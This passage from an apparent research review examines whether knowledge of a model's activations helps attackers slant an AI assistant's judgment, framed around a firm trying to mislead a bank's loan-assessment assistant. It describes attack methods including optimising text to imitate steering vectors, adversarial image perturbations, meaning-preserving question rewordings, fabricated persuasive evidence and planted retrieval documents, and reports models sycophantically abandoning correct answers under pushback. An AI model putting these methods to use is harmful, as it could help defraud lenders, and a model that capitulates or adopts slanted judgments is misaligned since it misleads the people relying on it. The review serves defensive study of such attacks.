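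Most of the model's normal processing lies outside the direction. An attacker who can add a vector can ignore this remainder, but it matters to one who can only submit a document, because the document has to act through that normal processing.

### What pushback does to two small models

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) first tested the models' behaviour. They asked Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B trivia questions, challenged each answer in one of four ways, and let the model answer again. None of the challenges proposed another answer or offered evidence. The table shows how often a model replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

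| Challenge | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain doubt ("Are you sure?") | 49.7% | 37.8% |
| Other people disagree | 42.1% | 45.1% |
| The user claims to be an expert | 37.7% | 37.2% |
| The answer upset the user | 37.7% | 52.4% |
| All four | 41.8% | 43.1% |

The overall rates are nearly the same, but the most effective challenge was plain doubt for Qwen and an emotional appeal for Llama. When Aamir and Bin Adil compared these two challenges on the same questions, the difference was statistically significant in both models, in opposite directions. An attacker can't assume that the form of pressure that works best on one model will work best on another.

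Llama also withdrew a right answer without choosing a new one in 8.2% of cases, compared with 1.4% for Qwen. When the first answer was wrong, the challenges led to the right one only 12.5% of the time in Qwen and 14.0% in Llama. Comparing these rates with how often right answers became wrong is somewhat unfair, since each question has only one right answer, but asking a small model to check its work seems to do more harm than good.

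The grading method greatly affected these figures. A reply like "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" contains the right answer, so a program that searches for "Mars" would count it as correct. Aamir and Bin Adil used another language model to identify each reply's final answer, which raised the measured rate of giving in by about 18 points for Qwen and 24 for Llama.

### A direction that disappeared under cross-validation

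Aamir and Bin Adil then looked for a direction that separated cases where a model was about to give in from cases where it would hold firm. They recorded the activation just before the second answer and subtracted one group's average from the other's. In a pilot with Qwen, the resulting direction appeared to work, with an AUROC of 0.81.

But they had tested the direction on the same 52 cases they used to build it. Each activation contained 1,536 numbers, enough for a meaningless direction to separate so few cases. The score was between 0.7 and 0.8 at every layer, which was a warning sign.

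Cross-validation guards against this. The researchers held out all the cases from one question, built the direction from the rest, and scored the held-out cases, repeating this for every question. Holding out whole questions was important because cases from the same question share most of their text, so a direction could score well by detecting which question a case came from. In the pilot, the score fell from 0.81 to 0.53.

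They also ran the procedure with shuffled labels to learn what scores meaningless data would produce. They ran it again on a property that certainly exists, which was whether the conversation contained a challenge. Before the main test, they decided that a useful direction would have to score at least 0.70.

With more data, the best cross-validated score at any layer was 0.582 for Qwen and 0.548 for Llama. Shuffled labels could plausibly produce scores up to 0.574 for Qwen and 0.581 for Llama, so Qwen's score was just above that limit and Llama's was below it. The direction for whether a challenge was present scored 1.000 in both models, which shows that the method could detect a strong signal.

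This result shows only that no single direction of useful strength was visible just before the answer, in these two models and with this amount of data. The models may still have an internal representation of giving in. The result is also a good reason to distrust any claimed direction that researchers have checked only on the examples they built it from. An attacker could easily trust such a direction and would discover the mistake only when the attack failed on a new question.

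### Reading the activations before or after the answer

In three other studies, probes worked well at detecting something related to sycophancy, so the failure in small models needs explaining. The studies differ in what the probes were meant to detect and when.

| Study | Model size (billions of parameters) | Activations read | What the probe separates | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | 30 | End of the answer | Agreement with a wrong claim from other answers | Over 0.97 in middle layers |
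| Baez and colleagues | 8 and 12 | End of the answer | Giving in from holding firm | 0.91 to 0.98 on the same type |
| Pandey | 1.5 to 8 | Before the answer | Wrong claims from right ones | 0.61 to 0.85 on plain statements |
| Aamir and Bin Adil | 1 and 1.5 | Before the answer | Giving in from holding firm | 0.55 and 0.58 |

The read-out position probably matters most. By the end of an answer, the model has already written whether it agrees, and a probe may simply detect that. Vennemeyer and colleagues' own checks on Llama 3.3 70B support this explanation. On factual claims, their direction scored 1.00 at the last two tokens but 0.56, close to guessing, one token earlier. Their vectors still changed what models said, so the vectors captured more than a record of the answer. But a high score at the end of an answer doesn't mean that anyone could have predicted the answer in advance.

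Studies that read the activations earlier succeeded at a different task. Pandey's probes detected whether a claim was wrong, and Chen and colleagues' early heads carried the opinion a user had stated. Neither involved predicting whether the model would give in to the user. The perfect score for detecting a challenge doesn't mean the outcome can be predicted either, since the outcome also depends on much else, such as how confident the model was to begin with.

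The choice of layer is a less convincing explanation. The two kinds of agreement separate only in the middle layers of larger models, but Aamir and Bin Adil searched every layer. They may have looked in the wrong component, though, because they read the combined activation to which all the heads contribute, where a signal from a few heads could be hard to find. They also used only challenges that named no alternative answer, and in Chen and colleagues' experiments such challenges relied on different heads than stated opinions did.

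Model size could also explain some of the gap. Pandey's probes scored 0.83 to 0.85 in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, the size of Qwen that Aamir and Bin Adil tested. A larger model may have a usable direction just before it answers, which Aamir and Bin Adil suggest testing next. The result matters most to an attacker who can supply only a document, because that attacker must influence the model before it writes anything.

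## Can an input reproduce what steering does inside the model?

Steering changes a model's activations directly, but the construction firm can only send the bank an annual report. With a copy of the weights, the firm might learn which change to the activations makes the assistant agree too readily. It would then need to find text that has the same effect. In theory, text can make a model behave as steering does, though it almost never produces exactly the same activations. In the most direct experiment, added text made small models answer in German about as often as steering did. Nobody seems to have published the same experiment for falsehood or sycophancy.

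### One formula for examples and steering

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat examples in a prompt and steering as two ways of changing how strongly a model favours one behaviour over its opposite. In their main tests, they showed Llama 3.1 8B a statement and asked whether it was something the model would say. Half the statements fitted a persona such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They preceded the question with up to 128 exchanges in which the model appeared to have answered as that persona. They also steered the model towards or away from the persona, using the usual difference between two average activations.

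The model rarely answers as a psychopath by default. As the number of examples grows, such answers stay rare for a while, become common quickly and then level off. Bigelow and colleagues describe this using odds. If a behaviour has probability p, its odds are o = p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.5 gives odds of 1 and a log-odds of 0. The function σ that turned a probe's score into a probability also turns log-odds back into one. Their formula is

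log o = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

- m is the strength of the steering (earlier formulas called this α, which has a different meaning here), and a is the amount that one unit of strength adds to the log-odds.
- b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples. It is negative for behaviour that the model normally avoids.
- N is the number of examples, and γ sets how much they count as evidence.
- α makes each further example count for less. With α = 0, ten examples would count ten times as much as one. With α = 0.5, they count about 3.2 times as much.

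The formula comes from Bayes' rule, in which the log-odds after seeing evidence equal the log-odds beforehand plus a term for the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues assume that every example is equally strong evidence for the persona over its opposite, so the evidence term would grow in proportion to N. Because real models learn more slowly, Bigelow and colleagues multiply the term by N^(−α), a discount based on earlier measurements of how models learn from long prompts.

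Steering changes the starting point instead of the evidence. This account assumes that the persona corresponds to a direction d and that the log-odds depend linearly on how far the activation lies along d. Adding m·d then changes the log-odds by m times the squared length of d, whatever the examples contain. The directions for different concepts must be nearly at right angles for this to hold, and Aidakhmetov and colleagues warn that they may not be.

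They also assume that the model answers as the persona exactly as often as it "believes" in the persona. This is a much weaker idea of belief than Herrmann and Levinstein's. A model that follows the examples only as a game, such as opposite day, would fit the formula just as well.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula by fitting its four constants to the model's average behaviour at some steering strengths and predicting its behaviour at others. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour averaged 0.98 over five personas. It was also 0.98 for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B.

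That is a very good fit, but the test was fairly easy. Most of the held-out strengths lay between strengths used to fit the formula, and a formula with four adjustable constants can fit many S-shaped curves. The averages also hide differences between individual prompts, which matter to the construction firm because it has only one report to send. The formula fails at high steering strengths because the model's answers drift towards random guessing. Steering also had no clear effect on phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft.

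In one of their additional tests, which is closer to the bank's work, the model had to label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative after seeing examples that systematically used the wrong labels. The formula predicted how often the model adopted the wrong labels with a correlation of 0.96, although the model needed many more examples than it did for the personas. So a prompt can teach a model to misjudge financial news, but a long list of sentences with obviously wrong labels would look very out of place in an annual report.

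### A threshold at 16 examples

Suppose, with invented numbers, that b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the log-odds are −4 + √N, so the behaviour reaches even odds at 16 examples. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds, the examples need to add only 2 more, which takes four examples.

| Examples | Log-odds without steering | Probability without steering | Probability if steering adds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
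| 0 | −4 | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| 4 | −2 | 11.9% | 50.0% |
| 9 | −1 | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| 16 | 0 | 50.0% | 88.1% |
| 25 | 1 | 73.1% | 95.3% |
| 36 | 2 | 88.1% | 98.2% |

In general, the behaviour reaches even odds at

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Bigelow and colleagues predicted these crossing points with a correlation of 0.97 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.91 in Qwen2.5 7B.

The same amount of steering raises the probability by about 10 percentage points with no examples, but by 38 at the threshold of 16 examples. The probability changes more abruptly if each example has a larger effect. With b = −20 and γ = 5, the threshold is still 16 examples, but the probability rises from 0.7% at nine examples to 99.3% at 25. A bank that tested its assistant with nine examples would see almost no effect and might wrongly conclude that the assistant was safe.

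In the table, steering that adds 2 to the log-odds replaces 12 examples. An attacker with a copy of the model could measure how much steering a behaviour requires, then use the formula to estimate how many examples would have the same effect.

But the rate applies only to the kind of example that the attacker has measured. Bigelow and colleagues used past exchanges between a user and the model, which an uploaded file normally can't supply. The construction firm can't use the formula to work out how much steering a few paragraphs about its order book would match, or how to write them.

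### Activations that no text can produce

Text is easy to translate into steering. The difference between a model's activations with and without an instruction is an intervention that has the instruction's effect. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) starts from this observation and looks for simpler functions that imitate such interventions.

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) prove a related result for a single attention head. A head's output is a weighted average of values from the tokens it reads. If a head reads one token with weight 2 and value 1 and another with weight 1 and value 4, its output is (2 × 1 + 1 × 4)/3 = 2. Adding a third token with weight 1 and value 8 to the prompt changes the output to (2 + 4 + 8)/4 = 3.5. We can get the same output without a third token by giving the second token weight 2 and value 6, since (2 + 12)/4 is also 3.5.

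Zhu and Zhu show that adding one suitable vector to the second token's activation can make both changes, provided only that some change to the activation alters the token's weight without altering its value. But the vector is exact only for certain states of the token whose output the head is computing, and the error can grow as the state moves away from them. Matching generally became less accurate when they added or steered more tokens. They do not claim that the equivalence holds for a whole model.

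The construction firm needs to translate in the other direction, from steering to text, and an exact translation almost never exists. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves this by comparing the number of possible texts with the number of possible activations. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 different texts of 100 tokens, but each text produces only one point at a given layer and token. These points have gaps between them, while activations can in principle take any value in a continuous space.

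Adding a random fraction to a whole number will not give you another whole number. Similarly, steering moves a model's activations to a point that some text could produce only when the steering vector exactly equals the difference between two such points, which has a probability of zero for a random vector. Real steering vectors are not random, because researchers compute them from the model's own activations, so Mishra and colleagues prove that case separately. They also show that even if someone deliberately chooses a vector that gives activations some text could produce at one token, the activations at the next token will almost certainly be ones that no text could produce.

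They then looked for matching texts in three models with about half a billion to one billion parameters. They tested two steering vectors, one that suppresses refusals and one that produces an "evil" persona, on ten prompts each. Their search could reconstruct a prompt from its ordinary activations, but it failed at the first token when the activations were steered. The nearest text was usually the original prompt, which produced an ordinary answer. The search considered only texts of the same length as the original, so it reveals little about what a long document could do.

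The firm also doesn't need an exact match, and Mishra and colleagues leave near-matches for later work. Their proof doesn't account for computers rounding numbers, although they got similar results from a model with heavily rounded weights.

Some of their other experiments suggest that the activations may not need to be close. In one, they showed Llama 3.2 1B examples of a model complying with harmful requests and then made a new request. With 32 or 64 examples, the model often stopped refusing, as it did under steering, but its activations were further from the steered ones than they were with no examples. In another, they gave the model a steered answer and told it to copy the text. It copied every word, but its activations still didn't match the steered ones.

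The theorem does not contradict Bigelow and colleagues' formula, because the formula describes how often a model behaves in a certain way, while the theorem concerns what happens inside it. An attacker who tries to match the activations may be solving a harder problem than necessary.

The same distinction is a reason to be cautious about treating a successful steering attack as proof that a text attack exists. Mishra and colleagues compared steering with a crude text-based jailbreak that controls how the model's answer begins. On Llama 3 8B, the text worked 93% of the time and steering worked 99% of the time. On a version of the model trained further to resist disturbances to its activations, the text never worked, but steering still worked 91% of the time.

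### Text that imitates a German steering vector

In the ETH Zurich bachelor's thesis *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) tested whether a near-match is good enough. The main behaviour was answering English prompts in German, which is harmless.

Akar made a steering vector from German and English versions of the same questions and answers. Akar then added the vector at the fixed tokens that separate a user's message from the model's reply, and recorded the resulting activations as a target. With the steering switched off, Akar searched for text that, when added to the user's message, brought the activations at those tokens as close to the target as possible. The search needs white-box access because it uses the model's weights to work out which changes to the text would help, but anyone can paste the finished text into a chat window. Winninger's *Subspace Rerouting*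 had earlier turned steering into changes to the input in models of up to 3 billion parameters, mainly to stop them refusing requests.

An input acts before the model starts its answer, whereas many steering methods keep intervening while the model writes. This difference may matter less than one would expect. Zhu and Zhu steered four models on five tasks for only a short span, starting at the last token of the prompt. This often kept much of the effect of steering the whole answer, even when the span was a single token.

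On 30 prompts, steering Gemma 2 2B at the fixed tokens produced German answers 90% of the time, and Akar's text did so 86.7% of the time, a difference of one answer. With so few prompts, the text's true success rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 95%. In three other models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, the text succeeded at least 96.7% of the time. The match was weaker for refusal, where steering Gemma produced a jailbreak for 50% of harmful requests and the added text did so for only 27.3%.

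To test whether the target inside the model was useful, Akar also searched instead for text that would make the answer begin with a particular German sentence.

| Model | Text chosen to produce a German opening | Text chosen to match steered activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 83.3% | 96.7% |

This is the best evidence in these experiments that knowing a model's activations helps someone design an input. But Akar tried only one German sentence, and another might have worked better.

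The limited vocabulary makes the search harder. With gentler steering as the target, Akar used freely chosen vectors in place of words and got Gemma to produce German 96.7% of the time, compared with 53.3% for real text. When Akar replaced each vector with the nearest real token, Gemma produced no German. The gaps between texts in Mishra and colleagues' proof therefore matter in practice, even for someone who would accept a near-match.

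The added text could also be converted back into a steering vector. For each prompt, Akar measured how the added text had changed the activations and used the difference as a steering vector. Steering with the average of the 30 vectors produced German 80% of the time, compared with 63.3% for the vectors from individual prompts, perhaps because averaging removes the peculiarities of each text. These results suggest that the texts worked partly by pushing the activations in a common direction.

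Two features of the experiment make it easier than the construction firm's task. First, Akar added the text at the end of the user's message, immediately before the tokens it was meant to influence. When the text came before the prompt, the best result for Gemma was 66.7%. The firm does not control where its report appears, and the analyst's question might come after hundreds of pages.

Second, Akar counted an answer as a success if a program identified it as German and the answer did not just repeat itself. Akar did not check whether the answer addressed the question. The experiment therefore tested one of the two conditions for judgment corruption, that the answer meets the attacker's objective, but not the other, that it is an appropriate response.

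### New prompts, larger models and readable text

Each text in those tests was made for a single prompt, but an attacker who does not know what the analyst will ask needs one text that works for many prompts. Akar searched for a text that worked on 20 prompts at once, then tried it on 30 new prompts and on other models.

| Text made on | The same 20 prompts | 30 new prompts | A model of similar or smaller size | A larger model |
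|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 90.0% | 73.3% | 65.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 95.0% | 80.0% | 95.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.0% | 96.7% | 95.0% | not tested |

The text made on Gemma 2 2B almost completely failed on the 9-billion-parameter version. Akar tested the other models on the original 20 prompts, so transfer might have been worse on new prompts. The construction firm can't count on the text working unless it can search for it using an exact copy of the bank's model.

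Most of these texts were also unreadable, and an analyst who noticed a line of gibberish in an annual report might investigate. Akar tried to fix this by asking GPT-5.5 to rewrite the text fluently halfway through the search, then continuing the search from the new version. The final text made on Gemma 2 2B produced German answers on 96.7% of new prompts. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, it produced them every time, compared with 5% for the earlier text.

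The obvious explanation is that the rewritten text contains an instruction to answer in German. GPT-5.5 may have recognised fragments related to German and turned them into a request. An instruction would work on new prompts and on a larger model, because both models can follow it. The activations were also about as far from the target as without the rewriting, so a closer match does not explain the improvement.

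Other results fit this explanation less well. When Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the text at the end of the search instead of halfway through, the result produced no German, so that rewrite can't have been a clear instruction. When it rewrote the text halfway through, the finished version worked on 83.3% of new prompts and on all of them with the larger Gemma. Akar suggests that interrupting the search gives it a better place to continue from.

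In a separate test, Akar started the search for each prompt from the words "Please answer in German" instead of a meaningless string. The success rates were the same in two models and slightly lower in the other two. The search changes tokens without trying to preserve the sentence, so it may well have destroyed an instruction that already worked.

Comparing the final texts with the plain request would have helped to settle the matter, but Akar reports neither that comparison nor the texts' wording. If the texts are instructions, using the weights added very little, since anyone can ask a model to answer in German. The construction firm's equivalent would be a sentence telling the assistant to call the debts manageable. That is ordinary prompt injection, which requires no knowledge of activations and can be looked for with a filter.

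### Why German is an easier target than falsehood

Akar tested only two behaviours, found very different results for them, and warns that these results can't predict how other behaviours will turn out. There are good reasons to expect truthfulness to be harder to reproduce than German.

The text can be expected to work only as well as the steering vector it imitates. Steering had a strong effect on Gemma, making it answer in German 90% of the time. But in one of Wang and Shu's tests, more than 80% of the smallest Llama 2 model's answers were still true after it was steered towards falsehood. A text that imitated that steering perfectly would be no more effective at producing false answers.

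Answering in German is also the same goal for every question, whereas a vector for falsehood doesn't specify which error the firm needs. What the target activations represent may also change, because a truth direction can reverse during a conversation. Activations that accompany a false claim in the attacker's copy might then accompany a true one in the bank's assistant.

It is also much easier to tell whether an attack has worked when the goal is German output rather than a false loan assessment. A program can identify German, but recognising a false assessment requires knowing the facts. An attacker who can't measure success reliably will struggle to choose the better of two versions of a text.

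Sycophancy has some of the same problems. Steering barely raised agreement with misinformation in Vennemeyer and colleagues' realistic test, so an input would have little effect to reproduce. Most ordinary sycophancy also bypassed the direction that Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu studied, so a text that reproduces steering along that direction could miss most of the ways words normally make the model agree.

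A user's stated opinion or a claim from a credible source already sways models, so an attacker may be able to get the same effect without imitating a steering vector. That attack's success wouldn't show that interpretability had helped.

No published study seems to have searched for an input that reproduces a steering vector for falsehood or sycophancy. Two related papers approach the question through inputs alone.

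*The Illusionist's Prompt* (2025) rewords questions so that models make more factual errors. On TruthfulQA, the questions about common misconceptions, the rewording raised a score for factual hallucination by up to 68.57%. It also led models to choose wrong answers in a multiple-choice version. Like steering towards falsehood, the method produces errors in general rather than a specific wrong answer chosen in advance. It also changes the user's question, which the construction firm doesn't write. The reworded multiple-choice questions had an average similarity of 0.67 to the originals, compared with 0.07 for random prompts. Some may therefore have changed in meaning, and some of the errors may be reasonable answers to a slightly different question.

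*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) puts false claims in a model's standing instructions, which an outsider normally can't edit. One claim is that New York is a Himalayan city and the capital of Canada. The model then answers questions that mention the true facts, and in a separate test it is told twice that it is wrong. A claim counts as surviving only if the model asserts it at the start and again after both objections. The same test could be useful for studying judgment corruption, because an analyst who doubts a loan assessment may well ask the assistant to check it.

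An experiment on falsehood or sycophancy would also need the comparison missing from the German one. If text that imitates a steering vector makes a model call bad debts manageable, researchers should check whether a plain instruction, a persuasive paragraph, or text chosen only for its effect on the answer does so just as often. Without this comparison, a successful attack would show that the model is easy to mislead, but not that knowing its activations helped.

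## Have normal-looking inputs been made that slant a model's answers?

Researchers have slanted models' answers with ordinary-looking pictures, reworded questions, invented evidence and one-sided documents. None of these experiments started from a truth direction or a steering vector, and some required no access to the model. An attacker would need better results than these to justify the effort of studying a model's internals.

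### Pictures that change the tone of an answer

Zhang and colleagues, who supplied the two conditions for judgment corruption, have also come closest to demonstrating it. They used MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, three open models from 2023 that accept pictures as well as text. For each of 15 photographs, they had ChatGPT write 100 questions a user might ask, and answers with the desired slant. They then made small changes to the photograph's pixels until the model tended to give such answers to 40 of the questions. They used the other 60 to test whether the effect carried over to new questions.

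They tried twelve objectives. A user would notice some of them at once, such as answering in French or adding an advertisement. The table shows four subtler ones and the share of answers that had each slant before and after the change.

| Desired slant | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 18% → 44% | 13% → 41% | 11% → 43% |
| Negative | 16% → 33% | 3% → 5% | 26% → 18% |
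| Republican | 0% → 45% | 0% → 18% | 0% → 27% |
| Democratic | 0% → 38% | 0% → 15% | 0% → 37% |

About 96% of the answers were still relevant to the question and the picture. Zhang and colleagues measured slant and relevance separately, but if 45% of MiniGPT-4's answers leaned Republican and only about 4% were irrelevant, then at least 41% both leaned Republican and were relevant.

The main failure was in making answers negative. LLaVA's rate of negative answers hardly changed, although a plain instruction to be negative raised it to 25%. InstructBLIP became less negative, but it also did so when told in words to be negative, so it may have been bad at following that request.

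A classifier trained on tweets judged whether answers were positive or negative, so these figures measure tone. A cheerful description of a photograph is very different from a false statement about a firm's debts. A single example in the paper is closer to the loan case. In it, an altered share-price chart led LLaVA to interpret the share's performance favourably or unfavourably, as the researchers chose.

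The effect was also fragile. When Zhang and colleagues halved the largest change they allowed to any pixel, MiniGPT-4's positive answers fell from 44% to 26%. Saving the altered picture as a JPEG brought them down to 23%, not far above the 18% for clean pictures.

Pictures made on MiniGPT-4 transferred well to the other two open models, but hardly at all to GPT-4o, the only commercial model tested. Pictures meant to make GPT-4o's answers positive lowered the share of positive answers from 28% to 23%, and those meant to make them negative raised the negative share only from 5% to 6%. Pictures meant to make answers neutral raised the neutral share from 67% to 83%, which might help someone who only wants a warning toned down. The researchers also made ten versions of each picture and reported the one that worked best, but an attacker who can't test on the target couldn't tell which version that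 was.

### Why pixels allow finer changes than words

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. An attacker who can raise or lower each value by up to three has seven options for each, which gives 7^150,528, or about 10^127,000, versions of the picture that look almost the same. There are only about 10^500 texts of 100 tokens, nearly all of them are gibberish, and very few would pass for a paragraph in an annual report.

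Tiny changes to a picture also add up. Suppose a picture has 150,528 colour values, and changing one of them by a single step moves some activation by 0.0001. An attacker who chooses the right direction for every value can move the activation by 150,528 × 0.0001, or about 15, without changing any value by more than one step. In real models the effects don't add up this exactly, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. Words can't be changed in such small steps, because an attacker can replace "manageable" with "moderate" but can't move it a hundredth of the way there.

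Pictures also produce activations in a model that text does not. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors that the language model processes alongside the words of the question, so altered pixels can supply vectors that no word would produce. This may be why LLaVA answered in Spanish 21% of the time when Zhang and colleagues altered the picture, but only 1% of the time when they asked for Spanish in words. Akar's search for text that produces German answers was also limited to the activations that text can produce.

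### Newer models and altered pictures

The models in those experiments are now old, but altered pictures still mislead much newer ones. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, a separate group at ETH Zurich, changed pictures so that several public image encoders produced activations resembling those for something else. They then showed the pictures to commercial models whose weights they had never seen.

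One test used eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Moon landing, altered to resemble the concept of fake news. Each of six models was asked five times whether each photograph was authentic. Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview called the events fake every time, Grok 4.2 did so 97.5% of the time, and GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick each did so 67.5% of the time. Qwen 3.6 Plus was wrong in 47.5% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 in 37.5%. Eight photographs are too few to rank the models reliably, but the altered images misled all six at least some of the time.

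The models' advice also changed. All the models preferred a $440 watch to a $50 one until the researchers altered the picture of the cheap watch to resemble a Rolex. Then they all recommended the cheap watch. Five of six models said in all five attempts that an acne drug known to cause birth defects was safe in pregnancy.

These attacks change what a model sees rather than how it reasons. An attacker can therefore obtain only answers the model would normally give about some other picture, which is narrower than a general slant. Neither the ETH Zurich group nor the other picture studies described here repeated the test of political slant on a current commercial model.

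Text in an image also makes the attack harder. When Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model. Altering the whole screenshot worked on some models, but not when the question directed the model to the text. Pictures of drug packaging needed a much larger change than ordinary photographs. Most of an annual report is text, and the analyst is asking about that text, so the construction firm would struggle to hide the note about its broken loan terms this way.

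Long answers can also expose the trick. Grok 4.2 wrongly warned that a common painkiller was unsafe in pregnancy, then named the acne drug that the altered picture resembled. When asked for a one-sentence answer, it no longer named the acne drug. The firm can't tell the analyst to ask for one sentence, and a page-long answer about its finances could expose the trick in a similar way.

As with steering towards falsehood, causing an error is much easier than causing a chosen one. The ETH Zurich group altered photographs of ten public figures so that each resembled each of the others. Four models failed to name the right person 84% to 96% of the time, but they named the intended wrong person only 22% to 54% of the time. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, found a wider gap in four small open models. Their changes ruined the description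 of a picture at least 93% of the time. They made the description match another randomly chosen picture up to 47% of the time with one model, but only about 2% with another.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples in which GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. These examples suggest that newer models still have the weakness, but they were selected and are about objects, so they don't show how often it matters. An attacker may not need such alterations, because *Visual Persuasion* (2026) found that natural-looking edits had large, consistent effects on models' choices even when the main content of the picture stayed the same. A company could make such edits to its product photographs and plausibly describe them as marketing.

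### Rewording a question without changing its meaning

A text attack has to change a model's answer without changing what the text means. In *SECA*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) used one language model to propose new wordings of exam questions and another to reject any that changed the meaning. They kept the wordings that made a wrong answer most probable. All of the target models normally favoured the right answers to the original questions.

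An attack counted as successful if at least one of 30 attempts produced a wrong choice and a false or unfaithful explanation. The success rate rose from 10% with the original wording to 37% with the new one for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 64% to 81% for Llama 3 8B. This measure is generous because a model gets 30 chances to make a mistake, as Llama's high starting rate shows.

The new wordings also probably did not always keep the original meaning. Two people checked a sample of the second model's decisions. Of the wordings it had accepted as equivalent, one person rejected 23% and the other 32%. Some of the apparent errors may therefore not be real, as with *The Illusionist's Prompt*.

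Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, tested a situation closer to the bank's. They gave models a document with each question and reworded only the question. An attack succeeded if it turned an answer that was faithful to the document into one that wasn't. One of their three datasets consists of long financial documents, and another contains documents deliberately written to contradict common knowledge.

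They tested five small open models and five commercial ones. The table shows results for the commercial models when the attacker could see only their answers and used a version of Liang and colleagues' method.

| Model | Financial documents | Documents that contradict common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 47% |
| GPT-5 nano | 25% | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 25% | 70% |
| GPT-5 chat | 16% | 57% |
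| MiniMax M2.1 | 51% | 57% |

A language model judged a new question equivalent to the old one if each implied the other. Two people repeated the judgments on 150 examples, and their agreement with the model was 0.64 and 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement about which answers were unfaithful was higher, at 0.80 and 0.86.

"Unfaithful" covers several kinds of failure, some of which would not help an attacker. In this test, 23% of the failures involved a model refusing, hedging or saying it lacked information, and 29% involved faulty reasoning. If a model refused to assess the construction firm's application, the firm would not get the loan. Sharma and colleagues also note that they tested mainly smaller models that do not reason at length before answering, so the rates may differ for the strongest current models.

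The firm doesn't write the analyst's question, so it would have to reword its annual report instead, which neither experiment tested. The bank's more immediate concern is that an analyst could get a bad answer by happening to word a question badly, even with no attacker.

### Persuasive false evidence

Adding a false claim is easier than disguising one as a harmless change of wording, but a model may reject a claim it has reason to doubt. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether invented evidence would overcome that doubt. They had GPT-4.1 use real news articles to write 4,800 false claims of varying subtlety. GPT-4.1 then drafted supporting evidence and revised it to remove conflicts with well-known facts. The target models rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

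The table shows the average ratings for the subtlest claims.

| Evidence supplied | GPT-5 | Llama 3 8B | Qwen-turbo with reasoning | Qwen-turbo without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.94 | 2.00 | 2.03 | 2.09 |
| First draft | 1.72 | 1.79 | 2.15 | 2.23 |
| After three rounds of revision | 3.91 | 3.39 | 4.05 | 3.36 |

The first drafts of the evidence did little to persuade the models, and they lowered the ratings from GPT-5 and Llama. The revised evidence raised every model's ratings past the midpoint of the scale. A single piece of it raised GPT-5's ratings by 85%, and GPT-5 moved further than the much weaker Llama 3 8B. Qwen-turbo was easier to persuade when it reasoned before answering. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes a model give more weight to whether the evidence is coherent than to whether it fits the model's existing knowledge.

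Wan and colleagues report an average rise of 93% across models, but the percentage depends on the scale. GPT-5's rating for the subtlest claims about doubled, from 1.94 to 3.91. If the scale ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the same change would be from 0.94 to 2.91, which is roughly triple. The shift in the models' ratings from doubt to mild belief is more informative than the percentage.

The invented evidence could mislead people too, since human experts judged 89.5% of it credible. Someone with no other source should probably take a claim more seriously after reading credible evidence for it. The danger is that the evidence may also change the model's advice. Wan and colleagues asked for advice on 800 matters before and after adding the evidence, and GPT-5's suggestions changed in 29% of cases, often from cautious to riskier ones. Some might have changed anyway if they had asked twice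 without adding the evidence.

The construction firm would not need a copy of the bank's model to do this. It could invent an expert's opinion that supports its finances and have any capable language model revise it. But a fabricated letter from an auditor is fraud, and one phone call could expose it, so the firm might prefer to use true statements.

### Documents planted where an assistant searches

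Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and give them to the model before it answers. If the bank's assistant also searches news and trade publications, the firm could influence the assistant through them without changing the annual report.

The planted material can be a tiny part of the collection. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier attack, PoisonedRAG, in which five false texts written for a particular question produced the attacker's answer 90% to 97% of the time, even in a collection of millions of documents. The number of planted texts matters less than whether the search selects them, because the model receives only what the search returns. In Yang and colleagues' own experiment with accurate but one-sided documents, the slant increased steadily as they planted more.

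Other attacks cover more questions or try to produce a stronger slant. *DiscourseFlip* (2026) plants a few documents about related topics rather than the topic the attacker cares about. The search finds them when a user asks a related question, and the opinions in the model's answers shift across the whole group of questions. For example, the construction firm might publish articles about the strength of the regional building market without mentioning itself. *DiscourseFlip* builds its documents using feedback from stand-in search and language models, so it does not need the target model's weights.

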